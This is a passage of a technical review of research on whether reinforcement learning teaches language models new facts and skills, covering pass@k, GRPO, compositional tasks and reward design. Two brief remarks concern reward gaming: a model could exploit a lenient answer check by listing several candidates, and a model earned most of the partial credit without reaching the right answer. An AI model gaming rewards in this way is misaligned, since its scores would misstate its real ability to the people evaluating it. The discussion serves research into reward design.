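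Training repaired a larger share of errors when the correct answer appeared more often among the 128 samples. It repaired about 52% of the errors on questions with 9–16 correct samples and about 84% on questions with 65 or more. When the correct answer never appeared, training still repaired 6–13%.

The last figure is the most relevant to whether training adds new knowledge. The training questions did not contain these facts, so the model must already have held at least some information about the answers. A researcher who relied on sampling alone might still conclude that training had taught the model the facts.

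Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the repairs, because an easily guessed answer would probably have appeared among 128 samples. Wording could explain some of them, because if the model always gave a correct answer in a form that the judge rejected, the team would have counted that answer as never produced.

The pass@k curves also suggest that training improved recall. After training, the models did as well with one or two attempts as they had previously done with 16 or 32. By k = 256, most of the gap between the models before and after training had closed. Before training, the models could therefore usually find the same answers, but they needed far more attempts.

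### Which training questions helped most

A question that a model never answers correctly gives it no reward to learn from, so one might expect the model to learn most from questions it sometimes gets right. Yang and colleagues tested this by training separate models on equally large sets of questions that differed in how accessible the answers were.

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
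|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3–64 combined | about 100% |

The questions with no correct samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. The shares for the three separate groups add up to 184%, so the model must learn largely the same thing from each group. The 83% therefore doesn't mean that the other questions contributed only 17%.

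These questions can provide rewards because the model attempts them so many times during training. A set of 10,000 questions contains about 1,800 of them, so 40 attempts at each makes about 72,000 attempts. Even if the model succeeded only once in 200 attempts, it would produce about 360 correct answers. The average reward on these questions rose steadily during training.

The gain on other questions is harder to explain. The model never practised those facts, so it must have learned something general about how to get from a question to an answer, but the experiments don't show what.

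The method did not work on SimpleQA, where the untrained models answered only 4–5% of questions correctly. If the success rate were 4% on every question, 82% of groups of five attempts would contain no correct answer and produce no update. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to this shortage of rewards. They found a similar problem on Natural Questions when they required an exact text match instead of using the judge. Qwen2.5-7B's score then rose only to 25.1, because many correct answers received no reward.

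A shortage of rewards can't fully explain the lack of improvement on SimpleQA, because models trained on the other question sets received plenty of rewards and still didn't improve on it. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters probably lack many of the facts SimpleQA tests, or hold them too weakly for this kind of training to bring them out.

### Medical codes and unfamiliar kinds of question

Specialist knowledge often has a structure that a model can follow to reach a fact. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the correct description of a medical code from four options. In one classification, code 57.95 stands for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly may find it by recalling the chapter, then the range 57.0–57.99, then the procedure.

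When asked only for the final answer, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 was right 54.1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, was right 77.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then told both models to recall the structure of the code and consider each option before answering. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1's to 79.2%, which cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5.

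The instructions contained no information about the codes, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have held much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack. This evidence is useful for judging a specialist model because it came from changing the prompt, without any training.

The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 reasons internally even when it gives a short answer, so the original gap is partly between a model that reasoned and one that didn't. The two models may also differ in other parts of their training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

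If reasoning models are better at following a hierarchy, their advantage should grow with the number of steps. The team tested this by asking models for the nearest common category of two patent codes. On a score for recalling the path between the codes, DeepSeek-R1 trailed 0.725 to 0.865 on the shortest paths and led by 0.107 on the longest. That fits the prediction, but each path length had only 20 questions, and the lead in final answers did not widen in the same way.

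Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on PopQA to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They estimated how familiar each fact was by counting how often its subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. The 731 training questions used pairs that never appeared close together, while the 208 test questions used pairs that did so more than 100 times. The model had failed all three attempts at every question in both sets.

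The two sets also covered different kinds of facts. The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions were mostly about composers, parents, capitals and birthplaces. Training therefore could not supply the test answers or give the model practice at that type of question, which makes the separation stricter than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

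| Training method | Correct test answers out of 208 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers | 2 | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 5 | 2.4% |
| GRPO on answers sampled once | 7 | 3.4% |
| GRPO, new answers at each pass | 16 | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, new ones for each batch | 20 | 9.6% |
| GRPO, new answers before each update | 21 | 10.1% |

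The methods that kept sampling new answers from the model as it trained did best. As a rare correct answer becomes more likely, new samples contain it more often, and training can strengthen it further. The only correct answers in a fixed set of samples are those the original model produced.

Penalising wrong answers seems to have added little here, since full GRPO got only one more question right than fine-tuning on fresh correct answers. Yang and colleagues found a larger difference on Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.0 after repeated fine-tuning on correct answers and 34.1 after reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the penalties matter, because Yang and colleagues drew new answers only once per round, less often than in the better version here, and a test with 208 questions could easily miss a difference of four points.

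The rise from 0% to 10.1% may overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose questions that the model had failed, and a few of those failures may have been bad luck. Supervised fine-tuning is a better comparison, and it reached 0.96% on the same questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar contrast, scoring 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

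Dolma is only a stand-in for the text Qwen3 learned from, so a pair that never appears in Dolma may still have been in the model's pretraining data. The reward also gave full credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model could exploit this by naming several candidates, and if the final test used the same check, some of the gain could come from this tactic.

Training improved access to facts in this experiment, but only slightly. Even on the most favourable reading, it left about 90% of the test questions unanswered, although their facts are common in text on the web.

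### How reasoning helps with a simple fact

A model has nothing to work out when it recalls a composer or a capital, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model's weights are the same in both cases, so any extra correct answers with reasoning must come from knowledge the model already holds.

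Reasoning raised pass@k on both question sets at every k up to 100, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. A model may therefore be able to produce a fact with reasoning even if it failed to produce it in 100 attempts without reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't seem to help by breaking down complicated questions. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions involve a single step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with multi-step questions. They identified two other reasons it helps.

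One way reasoning helps a model recall facts is by adding computation. The model processes every token it writes, which gives it more chances to find the answer even if the text is meaningless. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Accuracy improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell, and it never matched the accuracy with real reasoning.

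The other reason reasoning improves pass@k is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. The team extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any that revealed the answer. They then gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k.

One risk of the method is that the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the individual statements with web searches and found that reasoning with false statements was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

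Given these findings, tests should let the base model reason before it answers, as the trained model does. If the base model answers immediately, reinforcement learning gets credit for gains that a different prompt could have produced.

Ma and Hewitt (2026) made that fairer comparison in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already reasons, and rewarded it for answering TriviaQA questions correctly.

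| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 60.1 | 30.7 | 3.5 |
| After fine-tuning on its own correct reasoning | 63.8 | 31.5 | 4.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 34.9 | 4.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, turning reasoning off lowered the TriviaQA score to 45.2. Reasoning alone therefore added about 15 points, and reinforcement learning added another 10. The small rise on SimpleQA could be due to chance.

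Zhang and colleagues object that this experiment doesn't separate better recall from exposure to the facts during training. The objection is fair for TriviaQA, where the model trained on questions from the same collection. The gain of 4.2 points on Natural Questions is better evidence of improved recall, though it is much smaller than the gain on TriviaQA.

The scoring method also made a large difference. When Ma and Hewitt required the answer to match the reference exactly, the TriviaQA score rose by 27.1 points. When another model first extracted the answer from the response, the score rose by 9.9 points. Much of the 27.1-point gain therefore came from giving answers in the expected format, so a reported gain in factual knowledge is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers matched the answers.

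The reasoning didn't become noticeably deeper. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many cases the trained model gave the right answer sooner. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* gives several examples. When asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model listed Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" almost immediately.

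Another question was which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in. The original model answered South Africa. The trained model first suggested Mexico, which the Spanish name alone might have prompted, and then placed the dam on the Grijalva River in Chiapas. That detail is very hard to guess, so in this case at least, the model seems to have recalled something about the dam.

### When the reward reinforces false statements

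In all of these experiments, the reward depends on the final answer, but the update changes the probability of the whole response. If a model makes a false statement while reasoning but still reaches the right answer, training makes the false statement more likely too. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models retain such statements.

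They trained six open models with GRPO on two question sets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. For TriviaQA, they started from released, instruction-tuned models. For QuALITY, which contains questions about stories and articles, they started from models that had only been pretrained and trained them on the texts and on example answers before GRPO.

For each training question, the researchers picked an attempt that reached the correct answer, extracted a false statement from its reasoning, and made that statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement just before the relevant update with how often it did so during the rest of training.

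After the update, models chose their own rewarded false statements 4.83 percentage points more often. They chose false statements they had made on questions outside the training set only 0.17 points more often, so a general effect of training doesn't explain the rise.

A further comparison shows that the model retains a false statement it produced during training only if that attempt earned a higher reward than the others in its group. When the false statement came from an attempt with a wrong final answer, the change was usually close to zero or negative. On TriviaQA, it ranged from −0.1 to −3.0 points across the six models.

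A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, reject this a sentence later and then answer correctly. On TriviaQA, models retained such retracted statements about as strongly as statements they hadn't retracted, with an average difference of 0.08 points. This is consistent with the algorithm, which gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage.

The effect was strongest on difficult questions. If only 1 of 8 attempts is correct, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, whereas if 7 of 8 are correct, each correct attempt gets only +0.38. A false statement in a rare correct attempt is therefore reinforced much more strongly. This complicates applying the finding by Yang and colleagues that questions with no correct samples are the most useful for training. Their models answered without reasoning, so this kind of side effect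 could not occur in their experiments.

The false statements persisted through a second pass over the training data. A mild penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point. When "none of the above" was the right choice, models picked it 7.23 points less often after training with the reward.

Atmakuru and Goyal note that a model that chooses a statement from four options might not make the same claim unprompted. They also measured how likely the models were to write each statement in response to the original question. After the rewarded update, that probability rose sharply for statements on questions in the training set, but showed no comparable rise for statements on other questions.

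Much of this content may also not have been new to the models. Just before the update, they chose the false statements 61–80% of the time on QuALITY and 35–48% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random guessing. In many cases, training probably strengthened a mistake the model was already inclined to make. The models' answers to held-out questions still improved overall, by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY over two passes.

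Even so, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning only improves access to existing knowledge. The algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more likely, whether the statements in it came from pretraining or from guesses. This improves recall of true facts the model retrieved, but the model may also keep a correct guess as a new fact, along with anything it made up in the same attempt.

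Reinforcement learning is a poor way to add most facts because the model has to guess a missing fact before the reward can reinforce it, and it is very unlikely to guess something like an unfamiliar person's name. The reward can more easily reinforce false statements, because the model produces many of them. In the correct attempts that Atmakuru and Goyal examined, 27–55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement.

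## Testing for new skills

To show that reinforcement learning has taught a model a new skill, researchers must know which parts of the skill the model already had, and that it couldn't yet combine them. This is almost impossible with ordinary problems because nobody can check all of a model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing a task and teaching the model its parts themselves.

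### Combining invented functions

One test uses 25 short functions that change a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model can't guess from their names what they do.

The team started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first stage, they gave the model the definition of one function at a time and had it predict the output for many inputs. They kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. The model never saw the definitions again, so it had to store in its weights what each function does.

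The second stage used reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another. An exactly correct output earned 1 and anything else earned 0. One of the harder test problems asks for the output of func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function acts first:

| Step | Function | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | func_2 | removes vowels | htk |
| 2 | func_14 | doubles every character | hhttkk |
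| 3 | func_10 | alternates lower and upper case | hHtTkK |

The order matters because applying the same functions in reverse gives hhTTkk. Before reinforcement learning, the model considered only one function and answered hToEk. After reinforcement learning on single functions, it left out the doubling and answered hTk. After training on nested pairs, it reached hHtTkK, but only after a long stretch of reasoning in which it applied two of the functions incorrectly.

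Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pairs of functions from one set and tested it on combinations of functions from another. The model had learned each test function individually but had never been trained on combinations of them.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
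| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

A model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs did slightly better. Although this training included no problems with three or four functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems.

With more attempts, the starting model caught up on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues had found for mathematics. On five-function problems, the gap widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. So on at least about a quarter of these problems, the trained model found an answer that the starting model missed in all 1,024 attempts, which counts as teaching under the sampling definition. The three-function result is weaker evidence, because a success rate of 5% is easy to measure. Some of that 5% may also be luck, since a model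 can skip a step and still be right if the step changes nothing, such as removing vowels from a string that has none.

Training on pairs also changed the model's mistakes. Before it, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and most of the others misread it. Afterwards the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying a single function. The skill was still far from complete. A model that always handles the nesting correctly and applies each function correctly 90% of the time would solve 73% of three-function problems, although longer intermediate strings probably make the later steps harder.

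One weakness of the experiment is that the first stage may have made the model unusually bad at nesting. Llama-3.1 must have seen a lot of nested code in pretraining. The team then trained it on 116,000 examples that each contained exactly one function, which could have taught it to look for only one. Reinforcement learning may partly have restored an ability that this fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama model on nested problems, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

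The comparison with fine-tuning is also less decisive because the fine-tuned model sampled new solutions only once per round, for six rounds. On factual questions, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers nearly matched GRPO when the model sampled new answers for every batch. Reinforcement learning may have done better here because its samples were fresher, because it penalised wrong answers, or both.

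Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. They fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks but used reinforcement learning only on the string task.

| Training | Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basics of both tasks | about 17% |
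| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | about 20% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35% |

On Countdown problems with four numbers, the last model solved about 6% and the others almost none. A model that had learned to combine string functions but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Reinforcement learning thus improved how the model used the skills it already had, but didn't teach it the ones it lacked.

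### When models fail to combine skills

Other teams have found that models often don't learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that required two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training problems, none of which rewarded combining skills. Their own training run on single functions failed in the same way.

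*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills wasn't always enough for models to do the combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile, using chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine steps but doesn't create it.

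The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, and their starting model must have solved some of these, since it solved 5% of problems with three functions. A model that has never chained two problems would rarely complete a chain of three to five, so it would earn almost no reward. If so, both experiments suggest that a model needs some successful combinations before reinforcement learning can build on them.

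Combining also helps on more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked existing problems so that the model needed each answer to solve the next problem. It trained the model on chains of two problems and tested it on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
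| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains, but the models trained on ordinary problems already solved 40–70% of the chains. The experiment shows that the right training problems make combining more reliable, but not that the models had been unable to do it.

A model may also learn some combinations much more easily than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they hadn't practised. They mastered balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 20 − (12 ÷ (7 − 4)). The shape should matter less if the models simply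 had to learn to write longer solutions.

### Training for thousands of steps

A typical reinforcement learning run lasts a few hundred steps and covers one subject, so it might end before a model learns anything new. NVIDIA tested this with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger reasoning model.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which used about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that test whether a model follows instructions. The team trained the model in eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours in total.

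To keep the model's answers varied over such a long run, the team sampled at a high temperature and added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty kept training stable without tying the model to its original behaviour.

The main evidence for new skills comes from tasks that the base model never solved. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, the trained model achieved strong pass rates on such tasks and solved some of them every time. NVIDIA also reports that pass@k kept rising over thousands of training steps. The trained model's average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

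However, the puzzles are a poor test of what the starting model could do. Liu and colleagues found that it scored badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong format. A model that does this can fail thousands of times on a problem it can solve, so some of the 54.8 points must come from learning the format. Before claiming a new skill on a task the starting model "never" solved, researchers would have to extract its answers regardless of format and grade them again.

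Even after a very long run of reinforcement learning, the model often made little progress on harder kinds of puzzle, including games and visual patterns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning can help.

Four researchers who worked on *Scaling Up RL* also contributed to the critics' reply, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It counted the questions for which a model had at least one verified solution before and after reinforcement learning. Across the models and tests examined, more questions lost all their verified solutions than gained a first one. In Yang's comparison on competition mathematics, the ProRL model also ended about 2 points behind its base model at 128 attempts.

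These findings can all be true. The starting model had learned mathematics from a stronger model, so it already had broad coverage that further training could reduce but not extend much. It had probably practiced the puzzles less. Long training may have added skills there while narrowing the model's mathematics, but the formatting problem makes it hard to say how many skills were new.

ProRL also reached a plateau. After 3,000 steps, another 535 steps with 16 attempts per problem raised the average scores of NVIDIA's model by less than one point in each of three areas. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that 419 steps with 512 attempts per problem instead raised the programming score from 52.0 to 56.6 and the mathematics and puzzle scores by about two points each.

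That run took nearly three times as long as the one with 16 attempts. After roughly equal time, it led by only about one point. More attempts make it easier to find rare solutions, but the scores are averages, so they don't show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before.

### Adding a few worked solutions

Another option is to help the model with the problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). At the start of each round, the model attempted every training problem 256 times, and they sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They picked 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to these 20. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems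 suited to its current level.

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed on 538 problems, and curriculum training made 226 of these solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because the models also became unable to solve 38 problems they could solve before.

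This is one of the clearest reported increases in coverage, but reward alone didn't produce it. The models were also given up to 60 solutions written by a stronger model. The ordinary runs used for comparison had neither these solutions nor the selected problems, so we can't tell how much the solutions and the choice of problems each contributed. Twenty solutions per round are too few to cover many test problems directly, so the models must have learned something more general, such as a way of organising or checking a solution.

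Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved only 15.2% of the MATH500 problems on a single attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Most likely, the checker rejected many answers because they were cut off or in the wrong format. If so, training could raise pass@256 by teaching the model to finish its answers and format them correctly.

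Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a better test because its starting scores look normal. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a total of seven more problems out of 60. The counts of individual problems need some caution even for this model, because its test scores imply that it initially failed on 53 problems, but the published count is 86.

### Giving credit for partial success

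A pass/fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that nearly succeeds and one that is completely wrong. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial credit could help a model learn something it almost never does. In one experiment, the model had to produce a 68-character film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates".

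The partial-credit reward depends on how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the quotation:

reward = 1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer text

An attempt that stops after "chocolates" is missing 36 of the 68 characters, so its reward is 1 − 36/68, or 0.47. Under a pass/fail reward, it would get 0.

Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in 0.48% of attempts before training. Pass/fail training raised this to 10.0% and partial credit to 48.8%. But partial credit gives a version with "was" instead of "is" a score of 0.97, so correcting the last mistake adds little to the reward. After Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce the quotation more often, pass/fail training gave more exact matches than partial credit did.

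They repeated the experiment with one AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). One factor gives 51 pairs and the other 67, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. A judge model gave credit for five steps towards this answer, with more for the later steps. This scoring closely resembles a rubric reward, and whoever wrote the steps had to know the solution.

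Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer in 3.9% of attempts. Pass/fail training raised this to 10.2%, and training that gave credit for the steps raised it to 92.2%. Some successful solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues' results show that training can make a rare behaviour common. Before training, the success rate was 0.48% on one task, or about 48 successes in the 10,000 attempts they sampled, and higher on the mathematics problem, at about 5 in 128. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours a model has almost no chance of producing.

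Partial credit also failed when the starting rate was zero. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and still never produced it after training with either reward. A long text that has little to do with the quotation receives almost no partial credit, so the rewards for the model's attempts probably differed too little to guide training.

The researchers also made a version of the mathematics model that avoided the correct answer, 117. When it received credit for steps, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. The model earned 0.6 for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118 after failing to subtract the shared pair. A model can therefore earn most of the partial credit and still fail at the task.

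### Learning to use a dictionary and a grammar

A model that lacks a fact can read it in the prompt, and reinforcement learning may teach the model to better use what it reads. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, using languages that have very little written material. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, dictionary entries for its words, a few translated example sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar book.

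The training set had about 23,600 sentence pairs from 11 languages and language varieties, including four varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. The reward was chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with the reference, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The test was translation from English into five unrelated languages outside the training set. The table shows the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has only been pretrained.

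| | With dictionary, examples and grammar | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Reinforcement learning helped only when the model had the reference material, so the model had learned how to use such material rather than the languages themselves. Fine-tuning scored higher on the Romansh varieties in the training set, at 0.60 compared with 0.52 for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model also kept more of its score when the researchers removed the reference material, which suggests that it stored more Romansh in its weights. But fine-tuning made the model worse at using a dictionary for an unfamiliar language.

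One test sentence in Kalamang, a Papuan language, means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". When given the reference material, the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that Rustam wants to wash and feels cold. Without it, the model wrote that Rustam sees and hears the sound.

Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested more models, each without one part of the material. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 without the dictionary, to 0.27 without the example sentences and to 0.33 without the grammar. The model seems to have learned mostly to look up words and imitate examples, with little use of grammatical rules.

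The untrained model already did somewhat better with the reference material than without it, so this skill wasn't entirely new. The translations were still poor, scoring 0.27, and the team did not have human speakers assess them. But the improvement carried over to unrelated languages, which is good evidence that the model learned a general skill.

### New combinations, rare behaviours and missing facts

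How often the model succeeded before training, and what help it received, determine what each result can show:

| Result | Before the training in question | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five nested functions | 1% with four functions | new combination of known parts |
| Countdown with four numbers | almost no successes | probably a new combination, but a small effect |
| Chains of three problems | 40–70% | known skill made more reliable |
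| ProRL puzzles | no successes on some tasks, partly because of format | unclear |
| Curriculum training | no successes in 256 attempts | possibly new skills, with a teacher's help |
| Film quotation and AIME problem | 0.5% and 3.9% | rare behaviour made common |
| Translation with a dictionary | chrF of 0.18 | better use of facts in the prompt |

The tests with nested functions are still the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. This evidence is limited, because the model had learned every function by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began.

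None of these experiments clearly shows a model learning a fact from reward alone. The closest is a translation run in which Šnajdr and colleagues gave the model no dictionary, examples or grammar, only a score for each translation. The trained model reached 0.42 on two Romansh varieties from the training set, while the untrained model had averaged 0.22 across four. Its score on Kalamang rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, so a better answer format probably doesn't explain the gain on Romansh.

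Reinforcement learning probably made the model better at using what it had already learned, since Romansh is related to Italian and French and the pretraining data included a great deal of both. The model could also have learned some Romansh words from which of its guesses scored well. Testing it on Romansh words that have no close relatives in Italian or French, and that did not appear in the training sentences, would help to separate the two explanations.

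A model could in principle learn a fact it has never seen from a partial-credit reward. An edit-distance reward rises when a guess is closer to the hidden text than the last one, so with enough guesses a model could work out the text one character at a time. In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, the models that started at zero never worked out the text.

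## Estimating beforehand whether training can reach a behaviour

Whether training can reach a behaviour depends on both the base model's success rate and the training budget. A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts can produce the correct answer, but training may end before it does so often enough to learn from it. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With a success rate of one in 5,000, a run that makes only 5,000 attempts at the problem has a 37% chance of producing no correct answers, while a run that makes 100,000 attempts should produce about 20.

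*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which every attempt failed, the reward stayed flat, and the team lost 156 training steps. The team now chooses tasks that the model already solves "more than never" and checks that early groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. "More than never" doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured in their puzzle games.

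### Learning the whole skill or none of it

In these games, the locked chest blocks the way out of a room. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed.

The chance that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and to 57% after two. If only one try is left, the hammer is the better choice once this chance passes 44%. A good player therefore switches to the hammer after two failures.

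The researchers wrote all of the models' training text, 9 million games per model, so they could control how often a model saw a player switch at the right time. They varied this rate from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools on all nine kinds of obstacle, 19 learned it on some and 138 on none. Of the runs with small groups, 9 of 10 learned the switch when it appeared once in 23 decisions in the training text, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often. Reinforcement learning cut the probability of the rare switch by a quarter to a half, because using the key kept earning rewards.

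This all-or-nothing pattern probably occurs because a success on any obstacle strengthens the general rule for all nine, even for one where the model never tried the right tool during training. How often a model tried the right tool on a particular obstacle barely predicted whether it improved there. Whether the run as a whole had learned the rule was a much better predictor.

### Counting successful groups

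A group of attempts can reinforce the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does this with probability p, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This gives a count that researchers can calculate before training:

expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

Across 400 runs, a run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80. The table applies the formula to a run with 10,000 groups of 8 attempts, using the curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted to their runs.

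| Success rate per attempt (p) | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning in the puzzle world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80 | 90% |
| 0.0004 | 32 | 45% |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 7% |

When the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups can make learning less likely. Each group is more likely to contain a success, but there are fewer groups. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

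The design of the game explains this result well. A run with groups of 256 has only 400 groups, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them. In half of those 20, the step limit is too short to win by switching after two failures. That leaves about 10 groups that could contain a success, which is the number that gives one chance in ten. The same reasoning works for two further tests with groups of 256:

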